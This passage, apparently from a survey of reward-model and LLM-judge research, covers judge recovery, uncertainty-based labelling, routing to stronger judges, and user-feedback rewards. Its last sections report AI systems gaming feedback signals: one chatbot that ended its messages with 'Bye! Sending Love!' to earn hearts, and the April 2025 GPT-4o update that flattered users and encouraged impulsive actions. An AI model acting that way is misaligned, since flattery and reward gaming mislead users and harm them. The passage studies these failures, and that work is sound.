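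Recovery also fell short of the 27% that the formula gives for the within-prompt correlation, and ties are one likely reason. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. When there were only two responses to choose from, asking the judge to compare them directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs. But in a stricter best-of-4 test, where the judge compared all six pairs for each prompt, recovery was lower with comparisons than with separate scores, at 12% against 26% for GPT-4.1 mini on 100 prompts and 69% against 80% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts.

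The more dependable remedy is to test how well the judge chooses between responses. Landesberg recommends reporting the within-prompt correlation, the share of ties and the recovery, using candidates as similar as those the system will choose between. Adding one deliberately bad response per prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although the judge was no better at distinguishing between good responses. Recalibrating the scores with an increasing curve does not replace this test, because the curve preserves their order. Across five judges, it raised the overall correlation by 23% on average but changed recovery by only −0.3 points.

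This benchmark takes its reference ratings from scores stored in an earlier dataset. The prompts and policies match those of *Causal Judge Evaluation*, where GPT-5 provided the ratings, so the figures probably measure agreement with a model rather than with people. The distinction between the two correlations holds for any reference. In a smaller test, all five judges had a lower correlation within prompts than overall, and their recovery ranged from 19% to 69%.

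### Asking for labels where the model is unsure

Uncertainty estimates can also help developers decide which responses to send to a better judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a cheap AI judge should seek further guidance when it is likely to be wrong, which requires well-calibrated uncertainty. Gleave and Irving found no significant benefit from labelling the pairs an ensemble disagreed on, but some later methods have done better in simulations.

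*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies the Laplace approximation to the last layer of a small reward model. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses. The algorithm draws one set of weights from the posterior and picks the response that scores highest under them. It then picks a second response to compare with it, either another strong response or the one whose chance of winning is most uncertain. A parameter α mixes these two rules.

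After 1,400 comparisons, the best setting reached 59.7% accuracy on new pairs, against 56.1% for random selection, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, but they came from a single run. Random selection did worse with more data, which suggests chance affected the larger gap. The best setting in the larger test was α = 1, where the rival is always a strong response and never the most uncertain one. Comparing good responses with each other may therefore explain more of the gain than seeking out uncertainty. The labels came from another reward model, and Cercola and colleagues leave tests with human raters to future work.

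Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduce the computation needed for the Bayesian update. A Gaussian distribution over a million weights needs a covariance matrix with a trillion entries. They let the weights vary in only 200 directions, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries. They find these directions from the path the weights take in a short initial training run. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, then updates the distribution after each label without returning to earlier ones.

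The algorithm selects the label with the largest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions, both in bits. If one sampled reward model gives A a 90% chance of winning and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Each individual prediction has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. If both models predict 50%, the expected gain is zero because they agree, so the rule separates epistemic uncertainty from label noise.

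Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 labels per task. It predicted preferences at least as well as four alternatives and trained about five times faster than an ensemble. Most of the labels were simulated from the Bradley-Terry formula itself. When they used labels from crowdworkers, none of the methods fitted them well, which they attribute to differences in taste that a single Gaussian cannot represent. They have not tested the method on large reward models or as a defence against reward hacking.

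### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, consult the better judge during policy training. Their reward model takes two responses together as input and predicts the difference in reward, which avoids the arbitrary constant that comes with scoring each response separately. Its final layer approximates a Gaussian process, so its uncertainty estimate grows with distance from the training pairs. When that estimate exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, judges the pair instead.

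The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks when the system sends DeepSeek-R1 the most uncertain pairs or the same number of random ones:

| Benchmark | Share sent | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 24% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
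| RM-Bench | 27% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending 42% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieves most of the possible gain. Time falls by a smaller percentage than the number of calls, because DeepSeek-R1 takes longer on the uncertain pairs.

The effect on trained policies was modest. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 20,000 prompts and measured its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions on which a language model grades the answers. The win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone, 28.5% with a random 17.5% of pairs routed, and 29.8% with the most uncertain 18.3% routed. They trained for only one pass through the prompts and did not report a curve that would show whether routing delays overoptimisation.

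Uncertainty about a judge's scores can be a better guide to which prompts need checking than how close its top two scores are. Landesberg asked the judge for a 95% interval around each score, then consulted the reference ratings for the quarter of prompts with the widest intervals. This achieved 26% of the possible gain over choosing prompts at random, compared with 5% for choosing the prompts whose top two scores were closest. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference rating only 74% of the time, but they still helped to rank the prompts.

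All these methods can miss an error that the reward model makes confidently, such as a bias learned from the labels. Developers should therefore also collect labels for some responses about which the model is confident. They need these labels to estimate the average rating without bias, too. If people rate 20% of uncertain responses and 2% of the others, each difference between rating and score must count 5 times for an uncertain response and 50 times for any other, to represent the responses that nobody rated. If nobody rates any responses about which the model is confident, weighting cannot correct for the model's errors on them.

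### Few tests with human judges

Human judges have evaluated very few uncertainty-aware methods. Most of the trials described earlier measured quality with other reward models, and *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) used a language model instructed to rank responses as most people would. The human experts in the study by Duan and colleagues did not compare the Bayesian reward model with an ordinary one.

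There appears to be no published trial in which people compared a policy trained with an uncertainty penalty to one trained on an ordinary reward model and stopped at its best point. Such a trial would not be very expensive. If the true win rate were 55%, about 780 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50% at the usual significance level. If it were 52%, it would take about 4,900. Tracking how human approval rises and then falls during training would cost several times more, since people would have to judge many checkpoints.

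### User reactions as a reward

Companies with deployed chatbots can also use their users' reactions as human evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a user would mark a response with a heart, which happened for only about 0.1% of responses. They used the model to score ten chatbot versions' answers to 10,000 fixed prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions when real users tried them. None of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts.

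They then added the score to the chatbot's reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live experiment with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on the score raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. With too much optimisation, the model kept ending its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

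In this experiment, the reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, but hearts diverged from the other things users need from a chatbot. An uncertainty penalty would probably have helped little, because users in the data consistently gave hearts to warm farewells. The high correlation for the ten earlier versions did not reveal the problem, because none of them had been under pressure to produce such farewells.

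*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later report from Meta, describes repeated checks against users over a longer period. The researchers trained 15 successive versions of a model for conversations with fictional characters and refreshed the preference data between versions. They removed comparisons whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not rely on these features. One reward model guided reinforcement learning, and a second, which compares two responses directly, helped to evaluate the result. Both started from the same Llama network and learned from the same preferences, so they may share errors.

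The stronger check was a series of seven-day experiments with users, which compared each of the last eight versions with a baseline. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. This is evidence that regular contact with users can keep optimisation working as intended for several rounds. But these experiments measure the whole system, so they do not isolate the reward model's error, and more engagement does not necessarily mean better conversations.

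### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A check against users can fail, as it did for OpenAI with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what changed in training and why the tests missed the problem.

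OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the thumbs ratings probably contributed to the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the update relied too much on short-term feedback.

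Before release, the automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block releases over such concerns even when user experiments look good.

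The user experiment was a poor anchor because it had much the same bias as the new reward. Both measured whether people liked an answer at the time, so a model could do well on both by flattering users. In Afrin and Shihab's two-anchor method, anchors that share an error would likewise make the measured error too small. The expert testers were a more independent source of evidence, but they produced no score to compare with the other results.

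One case cannot show how often such failures happen. It also cannot show which change caused this failure, because OpenAI altered several parts of training at once and reported no results from training without the thumbs signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not include reward curves. The case also does not test uncertainty-aware reward models.
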